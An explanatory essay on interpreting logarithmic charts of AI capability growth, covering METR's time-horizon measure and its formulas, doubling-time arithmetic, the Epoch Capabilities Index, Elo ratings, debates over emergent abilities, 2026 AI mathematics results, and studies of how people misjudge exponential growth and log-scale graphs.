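# Reading logarithmic charts of AI progress and extrapolating from recent trends

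## Doublings, logarithmic axes and the measures of AI capability

People often describe progress in artificial intelligence by how many months it takes some measure of the best models' abilities to double. The charts behind such statements usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. The most widely shared of these charts comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It plots the length of software tasks each model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, against the model's release date. Extrapolation means extending such a line beyond the data, for instance to estimate when AI will be able to do work that takes a person a month.

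The chart first appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025). OpenAI's GPT-2, from February 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes on the original tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists that figure beside its later revisions.

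Suppose someone plots these three models on a chart ten centimetres tall. On an ordinary axis from zero to 110 minutes, GPT-2 sits 0.03 millimetres above the bottom (less than the thickness of the axis line), GPT-4 sits 5 millimetres up, and o3 is at the top. Almost nothing seems to happen for four years, and then progress suddenly speeds up. On a logarithmic axis from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, GPT-4 sits 63 millimetres up. Its release also falls about two thirds of the way between the other two, so the three points lie nearly on a straight line and progress looks steady.

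Both are accurate. The ordinary axis shows how many minutes each step added, about 5 between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and about 105 between GPT-4 and o3. The logarithmic axis shows growth as a factor, so the first step is larger (162-fold against 20-fold), though it also took twice as long. A reader who wants to know whether the rate of growth is changing needs the logarithmic axis. But it hides the size of the recent steps, because going from 2 seconds to 4 takes up as much room (8.6 millimetres here) as going from 55 minutes to 110.

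### The arithmetic of doubling

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period, and the doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. If a quantity starts at h0 and has the doubling time T, then after a time t it has reached

h(t) = h0 · 2^(t/T)

with t and T in the same unit. After one doubling time the exponent is 1 and the quantity is 2 · h0; after three it is 8 · h0. Taking the logarithm to base 2 of both sides gives

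log2 h(t) = log2 h0 + t/T

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. A steeper line therefore means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means that the doubling time has changed. Many charts mark the axis in tens instead of twos. That moves the gridlines and leaves the shape alone.

The number of doublings between two values h1 and h2 is

log2(h2/h1)

The increase from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3 is a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings. The two models came out 74 months apart, so on these two points alone the doubling time is 74/11.7, or 6.3 months. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days, just under seven months. They fitted a line to all the frontier models in their data (those among the most capable when they came out), and o3 lies above that line. Later estimates of the doubling time that focus on recent models are shorter.

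A doubling time is easier to judge as a yearly factor, which is 2^(12/T) when T is in months.

| Doubling time | Factor after one year | Factor after two years | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 40 months |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 11 | 23 months |
| 4 months | 8 | 64 | 13 months |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 102 | 12 months |

METR's first estimate of the doubling time was roughly seven months, and its latest is roughly 3.6 months, about half as long. After one year, the faster rate produces three times as much growth as the slower one, and after two years more than nine times.

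Errors in the starting value matter far less. If every measured value is double the true value, AI reaches any given level one doubling time later than the line predicts. If every value is ten times the true value, the delay is 3.3 doubling times, which is 23 months at the slower rate and a year at the faster. Kwa and colleagues could therefore allow for a tenfold error in their absolute figures and still expect, if the trend held, that within a decade AI would independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

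### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. METR estimates time horizons from people's times and models' results on a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite.

The first suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that took a programmer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names. Another 97, mostly from a collection called HCAST, took between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven, from RE-Bench, were machine learning research problems that took eight hours each. One nine-minute task was to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task was to write custom code for graphics chips so that a program for testing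 trading strategies ran 30 times faster. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks.

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which amounts to averaging on a logarithmic scale. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 2 hours, the task counts as one hour long, whereas the ordinary average would be 75 minutes. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no usable timings.

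Each model then attempts each task about eight times. It runs as an agent, which means it is combined with a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it act step by step. A program scores every attempt. Some scores are a matter of degree, and METR converts these to a pass or fail using a threshold that represents human performance.

The longer the task, the less often models succeed. For each model METR fits this curve to the passes and fails:

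p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability that the model completes a task, t is the length of the task in human time, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to one half, large positive numbers to values close to 1 and large negative numbers to values close to 0. The fit gives h, the model's time horizon, and β, a positive number that sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the difference of the logarithms is zero and p is one half, which is why h is the 50% time horizon.

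The same curve also contains the 80% horizon. Call that length t80. The logistic function reaches 0.8 when e^x = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so x has to be ln 4, about 1.39. With natural logarithms throughout,

β(ln h − ln t80) = ln 4

and therefore

t80 = h / 4^(1/β)

For any other success rate q, the 4 becomes q/(1 − q).

For example, METR reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. (METR later raised the 50% horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger suite.) The 50% horizon quoted there is 5.5 times the 80% horizon, so 4^(1/β) = 5.5 and β is about 0.81. With that slope, the curve predicts success on 86% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 26% of attempts at eight-hour tasks.

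It would also put the 99% horizon at about half a minute, but that estimate is unreliable. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks or small choices of method could substantially change the result.

Across the models in the first paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon and doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for the 50% horizon. By the formula, if β is the same for every model, t80 is a fixed fraction of h, so the two trends are parallel on a logarithmic axis. A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 16 months after the 50% horizon if the doubling time is seven months, and about 8 months after it if the doubling time is 3.6 months.

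METR's headline method lets the slope β differ from model to model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared it with a version that gives all models the same slope, which METR had also tried. The single-slope version was better at predicting results left out of the fit on 11 of 12 measures. Nguyen and Fithian write the curve as log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log2 t, a form readers may also see elsewhere. It is the same curve, with the horizon at h = 2^(α/β), but β is smaller because the logarithm of t is to base 2.

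Neither form includes a model's release date. METR computes each model's horizon from its passes and fails, and uses release dates only afterwards, to plot the points on the chart. The formula uses the logarithm of task length, but this does not force horizons to grow exponentially over the years. Nguyen and Fithian call the growth "entirely empirical".

A 50% success rate at a given task length reflects both differences between tasks and variation between attempts at the same task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

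### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the Elo rating

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which the research group Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. A single benchmark is useful for only one to three years before models solve nearly all its tasks and it can no longer tell strong models apart. The index overcomes this by linking 41 benchmarks through models that have taken several of them. Its formula, performance = σ(α(C − D)), has the same form as METR's. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's problems range in difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores, without using human completion times. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5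 gets 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so GPT-5 is not "15% better". The same 20-point difference corresponds to different gains on different tests. Between those two models, scores rose from 7% to 87% on a mock version of a US mathematics competition, and from 1% to 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

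The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, is calculated from contests between pairs. The winner of each contest takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise. AI leaderboards use it where no answer key exists and a judge can only decide which of two outputs is better. A lead of d points predicts that the higher-rated side wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 64% for 100 points, 76% for 200 and 91% for 400. Every 120 points doubles the odds of winning. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the company's Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 67 points at building interactive 3D scenes. On the usual scale, that means winning about 60 contests in 100. A rating describes a model only in relation to the others on the list, so if all of them improved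 equally, the differences between their ratings would not change.

In all three measures, the logistic function converts a difference into a chance of success or an expected score. For Elo and the ECI, the difference is between published points. For the time horizon, it is between logarithms, but METR publishes h itself, in minutes and hours. Charts of the ECI therefore have an ordinary axis, while charts of time horizons usually have a logarithmic one. If 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, an ECI line that rises by the same number of points each year describes the same history as a time horizon that grows exponentially. The two differ mainly in their units, though someone who compares the straight ECI line with a time-horizon curve on an ordinary axis may conclude that one shows slow, even progress and the other an explosion. This comparison doesn't establish whether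 a point or a doubling means the same thing at every level of capability.

### Readings from late 2026, and a common mistake

By spring 2026, METR's 228 tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used new and longer tasks. It estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, which makes the 27-hour figure less certain than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation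 tried, while the horizons themselves changed much more.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press account, reported that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. This is compatible with a 27-hour horizon, because a model can sometimes finish tasks longer than its horizon. If a model with that horizon has a slope like GPT-5's, the formula gives it a 42% chance of finishing a 40-hour task. Its horizon would have to grow by 0.57 doublings, about two months' progress at the current rate, to give it a 50% chance.

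Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists ECI scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November listed a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's three-point rise is probably a side effect of the method, since Epoch AI fits all the scores together and a model's score can shift when results for other models come in. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index later in the month, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

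The hours on METR's chart are the time a task takes a skilled person who is new to the project, such as a contractor, who needs longer than the engineer who built it. They measure how difficult the task is, and METR leaves the time the AI takes out of the calculation. The most common mistake about the chart is to take a 27-hour horizon to mean that an AI can work unattended for 27 hours. The mistake is easy to make because the axis is in hours and the chart is about AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) repeats a remark from MIT Technology Review that people often misread the original plot because its measures are complicated.

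METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up in stages. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a task that takes a person 27 hours in about five and a half hours.

A long run also doesn't prove that an agent has a long time horizon. If an agent spends a weekend on 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems, it has done a one-hour task 1,000 times by METR's definition, because 1,000 people could have split the work. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes the next fault, so nobody can start the later steps without knowing the results of the earlier ones.

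## Why steady growth can look flat and then sudden

METR's time horizons grew at a fairly steady rate from 2019 to 2025, but on an ordinary axis they look flat for four years and then rise suddenly. The choice of what to measure can also make steady growth look flat and then sudden, such as when the measure is whether a model passes a test, gets a whole answer right or beats a human opponent. These causes often act together, but some produce a much sharper rise than others.

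### Far below the target

A quantity at 1% of a target has to double about 6.6 times (log2 of 100) to reach it. That takes two years at 3.6 months per doubling, and almost four years at seven months. On a linear chart ten centimetres tall with the target at the top, the quantity starts 1 millimetre above the bottom. At the faster rate, it is 1 centimetre above the bottom after a year. It rises the other nine centimetres in the second year, five of them in the last 3.6 months.

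The journalist Kevin Drum illustrated this in a 2013 article for Mother Jones. Lake Michigan is empty in 1940, and you add one fluid ounce of water, then two ounces 18 months later, four ounces 18 months after that, and so on. In ConservativeHome's retelling, the water is barely detectable after 50 years, there are a few inches of it here and there by 2010, and the lake is full by 2025. The numbers are correct. There are ten doublings in the 15 years from 2010 to 2025, so in 2010 the lake holds about a thousandth of its final volume. The full lake is about 85 metres deep on average, and a thousandth of that is 8.5 centimetres, or about three inches.

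Drum chose this lake because its volume in fluid ounces roughly matches the human brain's processing power in calculations per second. The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013) quotes the passage about the flat stretch, in which computers went from a trillionth of the brain's power to a billionth, a millionth and then a thousandth. None of this seemed like progress toward artificial intelligence, because a thousandth of a brain is not much more than a hamster's. Each of those steps took ten doublings, and the last step to a whole brain takes ten more. But the growth rate, the size of the lake and the idea that a full lake means intelligence are all assumptions, and Drum acknowledged that raw speed was not the same as intelligence.

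It is tempting to look for the moment when such a curve takes off. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, write that exponential growth appears slow at first and then becomes explosive. Nothing in the formula changes at that moment, though. If the latest value is at the top of an ordinary axis, an exponential curve passes a tenth of the chart's height 3.3 doublings before the end. With a doubling time of seven months, that is 23 months before the latest point, whatever the date. Someone who drew the chart in March 2023, with GPT-4 at the top, would have put the takeoff in 2021. Someone who drew it in April 2025, with o3 at the top, would have put it in 2023. (People are also poor at extending such curves by eye, as experiments on perception show.)

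### Success rates on a fixed task

A person with a particular job in mind cares less about the time horizon than about whether the model can do the job. By METR's formula, the success rate on a task of length t is 10% when β(ln h − ln t) equals −ln 9, and 90% when it equals +ln 9. Subtracting one from the other gives the growth in h between those two points:

ln(h90/h10) = 2 ln 9 / β

Here h10 and h90 are the 50% horizons at which the model succeeds on 10% and 90% of attempts at the task. Dividing by ln 2 turns this into doublings:

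doublings from 10% to 90% = 2 log2(9) / β = 6.34/β

With GPT-5's β of about 0.81, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 7.8 doublings, a 220-fold increase in the time horizon. That is 28 months at 3.6 months per doubling and about four and a half years at seven. For an eight-hour task, if later models keep GPT-5's slope, it looks like this:

| 50% horizon | Predicted success on an eight-hour task | Months elapsed at 3.6 per doubling |
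|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 3% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 9% | 7 |
| 2 hours | 24% | 14 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 22 |
| 32 hours | 76% | 29 |
| 128 hours | 91% | 36 |

No single doubling adds more than 14 percentage points, so this mechanism is gradual on its own, and anyone who tested a model every year would see the change coming. A larger β would make the rise faster. With a β of 4, the same rise would take 1.6 doublings, or less than six months at the current rate.

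The rise can still seem sudden to a user. METR's curve averages over many tasks of the same length, some of which a given model always completes and some of which it never does. Someone who keeps trying one task may see it go from never working to always working between two releases, while the average rises only slightly. Requiring a minimum reliability can have the same effect. A firm that will hand over eight-hour tasks only at 80% reliability has no use for the model until its 50% horizon reaches 44 hours, and may then hand over all of them at once.

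### All-or-nothing scores

Chains of steps produce a sharper rise. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing is then p^n. If the error rate per step keeps halving, the scores are:

| Errors per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | almost 0 |
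| 10% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 78% | 28% |
| 0.63% | 88% | 53% |
| 0.31% | 94% | 73% |

The longer chain rises later, but not much more steeply. For a small error rate e, p^n is close to exp(−ne), which climbs from 10% to 90% in about 4.5 halvings of e, however long the chain. Halving the error rate doubles the length of chain that succeeds half the time, so these halvings are comparable to doublings on METR's curve. The big difference between the two curves is below 10%. Two doublings before METR's curve reaches 10%, the success rate is already 3.5%, while two halvings before a chain reaches 10%, it is about 0.01%, and a 100-question test would almost certainly give a score of zero. Real agents can notice a mistake and go back, so they can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

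This arithmetic was at the centre of a dispute about "emergent abilities". Researchers used the term for abilities that small language models lacked and large ones had, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. If the chance of getting each token right (a token is a small piece of text, such as a digit) improves smoothly with a model's size, a score that requires every token to be right can stay near zero and then rise sharply.

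Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this on four models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the largest 500 times the size of the smallest. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only a perfect answer counted, performance on answers of four or five digits appeared to jump with model size. When they marked the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, the jump turned into a smooth improvement. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on perfect answers, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^n predicts.

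Their other evidence came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. At most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods showed possible emergence, and two accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent. One requires an exact match with the right answer. The other gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option of several. They also produced "emergent" abilities on purpose by scoring image-processing networks more strictly.

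Later work showed that this explains some jumps but not others. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the test for emergence that Schaeffer and his co-authors applied to BIG-Bench. The test divides the total gain by the size of a typical step. For four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is (90 − 5)/10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent even though the last step is plainly a jump. It is also a jump in the odds of success, which roughly double at each of the first two steps and then grow 36-fold.

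In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues looked for jumps in test scores that remain when the scoring method changes. They trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the team also used a continuous measure, the probability the models gave to the correct answer, and found the same threshold. Once the loss fell below that threshold, scores climbed gradually rather than jumping.

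Smooth scores can also be hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines each step in scoring multiple-choice questions. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the raw probability the model gave to the correct answer rose closely with the computing power used in training (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Adjusting for the probabilities of the wrong options reduced that share to 40%. The share fell because the adjusted score depends on how much the model favours each wrong option, which fluctuates. The Brier score, a continuous measure that the 2023 paper had used to make jumps disappear, did not restore predictability.

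*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that chance also plays a part. Repeated training runs of the same network on addition, differing only in the random seed, fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures while a small model was learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which of them reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

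*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also raises a disagreement about what to measure. A sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong, so for someone who needs correct sums, the abrupt score is the accurate one, and the smooth score is useful mainly as advance notice. The horizontal axis in all these experiments is a model's size, its loss or its progress through training. A jump on such a chart may not appear on a chart with dates, because companies release models at intervals and change many things between them.

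### Overtaking a rival

The outcome of a contest depends on the gap between the two sides, and computer chess is the usual example. According to Andy Jones's essay *Horses*, quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026), chess programs improved by 50 Elo points a year for 40 years from 1985. Jones writes that a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later.

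The rating formula gives a slower reversal. At 50 points a year, the computer gains 500 points in ten years. If it starts 250 points behind the grandmaster and finishes 250 ahead, the grandmaster's expected score falls from 81% to 19%. A fall from 90% to 10% takes 763 points, or about 15 years. Jones's starting date is also debatable, since IBM's Deep Blue, running on special hardware, had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

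The chance of winning a match changes faster than the chance of winning a single game. A player rated 100 points above an opponent wins 64% of games and, ignoring draws, about 91% of 21-game matches. So if a computer goes from 100 points behind to 100 ahead, which takes four years at Jones's rate, its chance of winning a game rises from 36% to 64%, while its chance of winning such a match rises from about 9% to 91%. Titles are decided by matches and news reports focus on them, so the public sees the faster change.

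The underlying ratings rose much more steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best program's rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018. The only notable jump came in 2008 and was worth about four years of normal progress. Ratings rose even through much of the 1990s, when interest in AI was low. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. Human ratings run from about 800 to 2,882, so programs gained an average of about 42 points a year. At that rate, computers would have overtaken a player rated 400 points below the champion nearly ten years before they overtook the champion.

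Slow, steady growth can also lead to sudden replacement, as it did for the horses in Jones's title. A set of notes on the essay, *step changes from steady progress*, gives the improvement in engines as about 20% a decade, a doubling time of 38 years. Horses kept their jobs for 120 years, and then about 90% of those in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

### The mathematics results of 2026

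On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open mathematical problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). Many mathematicians had not expected anything like it. One of them, Tim Santens, had thought of a result in the October release, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction", according to *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

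A count of famous open problems solved by AI would have stayed at or near zero through 2025, even though models were getting better at easier problems. Scores on the FrontierMath benchmark, for example, rose between 2024 and 2025. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve any high-school competition problems in 2024, won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős earlier in 2026. About a month before Patel wrote, a model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

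By July, AI systems had also made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. In August the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, described the field as at the start of a massive explosion of output. But Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that same month that AI's greatest successes had so far come from the Erdős problems. People could tell from the finer measures that AI was approaching research mathematics, but not in which month famous problems would fall. Patel's milestones can't settle whether progress was speeding up either, because nobody knows how far apart in difficulty they are. The step from Olympiad problems to Erdős problems could be larger or smaller than the next one.

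The October release was large mostly because OpenAI attempted so many problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results represent a success rate of about 9%. About 63% of the results were full solutions, and another 27% covered special cases. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which made so many attempts affordable. A model with a tenth of the success rate would have produced 37 results from the same problems, still a remarkable number. OpenAI also published everything at once, so outsiders saw weeks or months of private work on a single day.

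The two formulas for success imply very different times for such a rise. Suppose a model solves one of the 4,000 problems and a later one solves 372. On METR's curve with GPT-5's slope, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success by 1.76, so the rise takes 10.6 doublings, or more than three years at 3.6 months each. If instead a single false step ruins a proof, the same rise takes only 1.8 halvings of the error rate, or about six and a half months at one halving every 3.6 months. Mathematical proofs are probably somewhere in between, since a model can find and repair a false step. AI went from Erdős problems to the October results within a year, which could have happened without any change in the underlying rate of improvement.

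There is separate evidence that the rate did change. Patel cites METR, which concluded after three months of working inside Anthropic that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as it had a year earlier. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, also describes an acceleration, from the first signs a decade ago to rapid progress in the summer and autumn of 2026. METR's finding is the stronger evidence, because Aaronson is giving an outsider's impression and METR's finding doesn't depend on when famous problems happened to be solved.

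### Telling slow progress from none

Steady growth can look the same as no growth on an ordinary chart. If one ability starts at 0.01% of some target and doubles every 3.6 months, while another stays at 0.01%, the first will reach 0.1% after a year. On a chart ten centimetres tall that runs from zero to the target, the two will be less than a tenth of a millimetre apart. Since both would produce the same flat line, seeing that line is no reason to favour either possibility. The argument that a flat chart is just what an exponential looks like before it takes off could be made equally well about something that will never grow.

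For the same reason, a flat chart is poor evidence that models aren't improving. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of scoring zero out of 100, and one that succeeds 3% of the time has a 5% chance. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Checking that many answers is cheap if a program can do it and expensive if experts have to.

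Giving a model more attempts can reveal progress below the threshold, as can giving partial credit when a task breaks into steps that someone can mark separately. METR's method uses shorter tasks. A model that fails every eight-hour task may have gone from completing 2-minute tasks to completing 20-minute ones, which is 3.3 doublings. Chess programs that always lose to grandmasters can be tested against each other. On a logarithmic axis, each of these measures would show whether an ability is growing.

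A finer measure helps only if improving on it eventually improves the result people care about. In experiments by Du and colleagues, models that did no better than guessing on exam questions were still getting better at predicting text, so the loss distinguished a model that was learning from one that had stopped. But a model whose loss levelled off at 2.3 would have kept scoring no better than guessing, and the researchers found the loss at which scores began to rise only by training models past it.

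The Brier score can improve even when a model knows no more answers than before. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option, so lower is better. A model that picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 100% averages 1.5. If it learns to give every option 25%, its score falls to 0.75, though it still knows none of the answers. Du and colleagues saw the Brier score fall on exam questions before accuracy changed, and warned that such a fall doesn't always mean a model has improved at the task.

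Hindsight makes this worse, because after any jump, someone who looks through enough measures will find one that rose smoothly beforehand. The evidence is much stronger if people chose the measure in advance, or if it had also risen before earlier successes on similar tasks.

A jump is a real change of pace if the finer measure also bends on a logarithmic axis and keeps its new slope. Suppose time horizons have been doubling every seven months, and then a model released seven months after the previous leader has four times its horizon. If the next model, seven months later, only doubles the horizon, the line has shifted up by one doubling but its slope hasn't changed. The 2008 jump in chess ratings was a one-time shift like this. If the next two models each quadruple the horizon at the same seven-month intervals, the doubling time has fallen to three and a half months. METR's time horizons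 show a lasting speedup of this second kind around 2024.

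## How people misjudge doublings and logarithmic charts

Even people who know that a quantity is growing exponentially usually expect it to grow much less than it will. Psychologists have studied this error, called exponential growth bias, since the 1970s. A logarithmic axis removes part of the problem by turning the curve into a straight line, but many readers then misread the axis.

### Continuing an exponential series

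In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponentially growing series by intuition. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarise the answers with a simple model. If the true series is

y = e^(bx)

people continued it roughly as

y = α · e^(βbx)

where α was 1 or slightly more and β was usually below 0.2. In other words, they used less than a fifth of the true exponent.

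A β of 0.2 makes the doubling time seem five times as long as it is. Someone who made this error about METR's time horizons would treat a doubling time of 3.6 months as 18 months. They would expect horizons to grow 2.5-fold in two years instead of about 100-fold.

Wagenaar and Timmers found that showing people more of the series didn't help. Their 1977 paper, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, reports a much smaller error when the series was inverted so that it fell instead of rising. About a quarter of the people who saw the falling series as numbers got it right. Writers can often present AI progress this way, for example by giving the falling price of a fixed task instead of the rising amount of work a dollar buys.

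The usual definition of exponential growth bias is "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", which *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes from Stango and Zinman's 2009 study of household finance. Someone who ignores compounding expects savings at 7% annual interest to grow 3.8-fold in 40 years, but they actually grow 15-fold.

In the second half of March 2020, when the growth of the pandemic was in the news every day, Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three online studies with Americans, reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020). In the first study, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and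 they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

In the third study, all participants read the current number of infections and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. That is five doublings, a 32-fold increase. One group first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, and its final estimates were 2.7 times as high as those of people who estimated only the final number. A reader of METR's chart can use the same method. From a horizon of 27 hours, three doublings give 54, 108 and 216 hours, and at 3.6 months each they take just under 11 months.

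### Reading a logarithmic axis

*The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in April 2020 in which about 2,000 US residents saw a graph of the country's COVID-19 deaths. Roughly half saw it with an ordinary axis and the rest with a logarithmic one. Participants had to say whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. With the ordinary axis, 84% answered correctly, but only 41% did with the logarithmic axis. On a similar question about an invented infection, the study's regression implies that 92% answered correctly with the ordinary axis and 10% with the logarithmic one.

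When the growth rate is falling, the curve on a logarithmic chart gets flatter even while each week adds more deaths than the last, so someone who reads height as a number of deaths picks the wrong week. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers.

They also forecast the death toll for 25 April, a week ahead. The toll was 39,014 when the experiment began and had reached 54,256 by that date. The average forecast was 63,429 among people who saw the ordinary graph and 71,250 among those who saw the logarithmic one. The logarithmic group expected more deaths but was less worried about the health crisis. The researchers suggest that the flatter curve reassured people, while the high numbers at the top of the axis raised their forecasts.

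The questions favoured the ordinary axis, which directly shows how much each week adds. A reader made this objection in a comment under the team's blog article, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, and suggested asking whether transmission had slowed or what would happen four weeks ahead. The researchers replied that they couldn't rule out that people would do better with the logarithmic graph on other questions.

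*Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments* (Ryan and Evers, 2021) also found that the logarithmic axis made growth look slower. In one sample of 265 people, the average rating of how fast cases were growing was 5.3 out of 7 with an ordinary axis and 4.5 with a logarithmic one. Ratings of danger differed much less, at 5.85 and 5.67. A larger study of 891 people found that the logarithmic axis lowered both ratings and reduced support for policies against the virus. A short explanatory video, tested on another sample, reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

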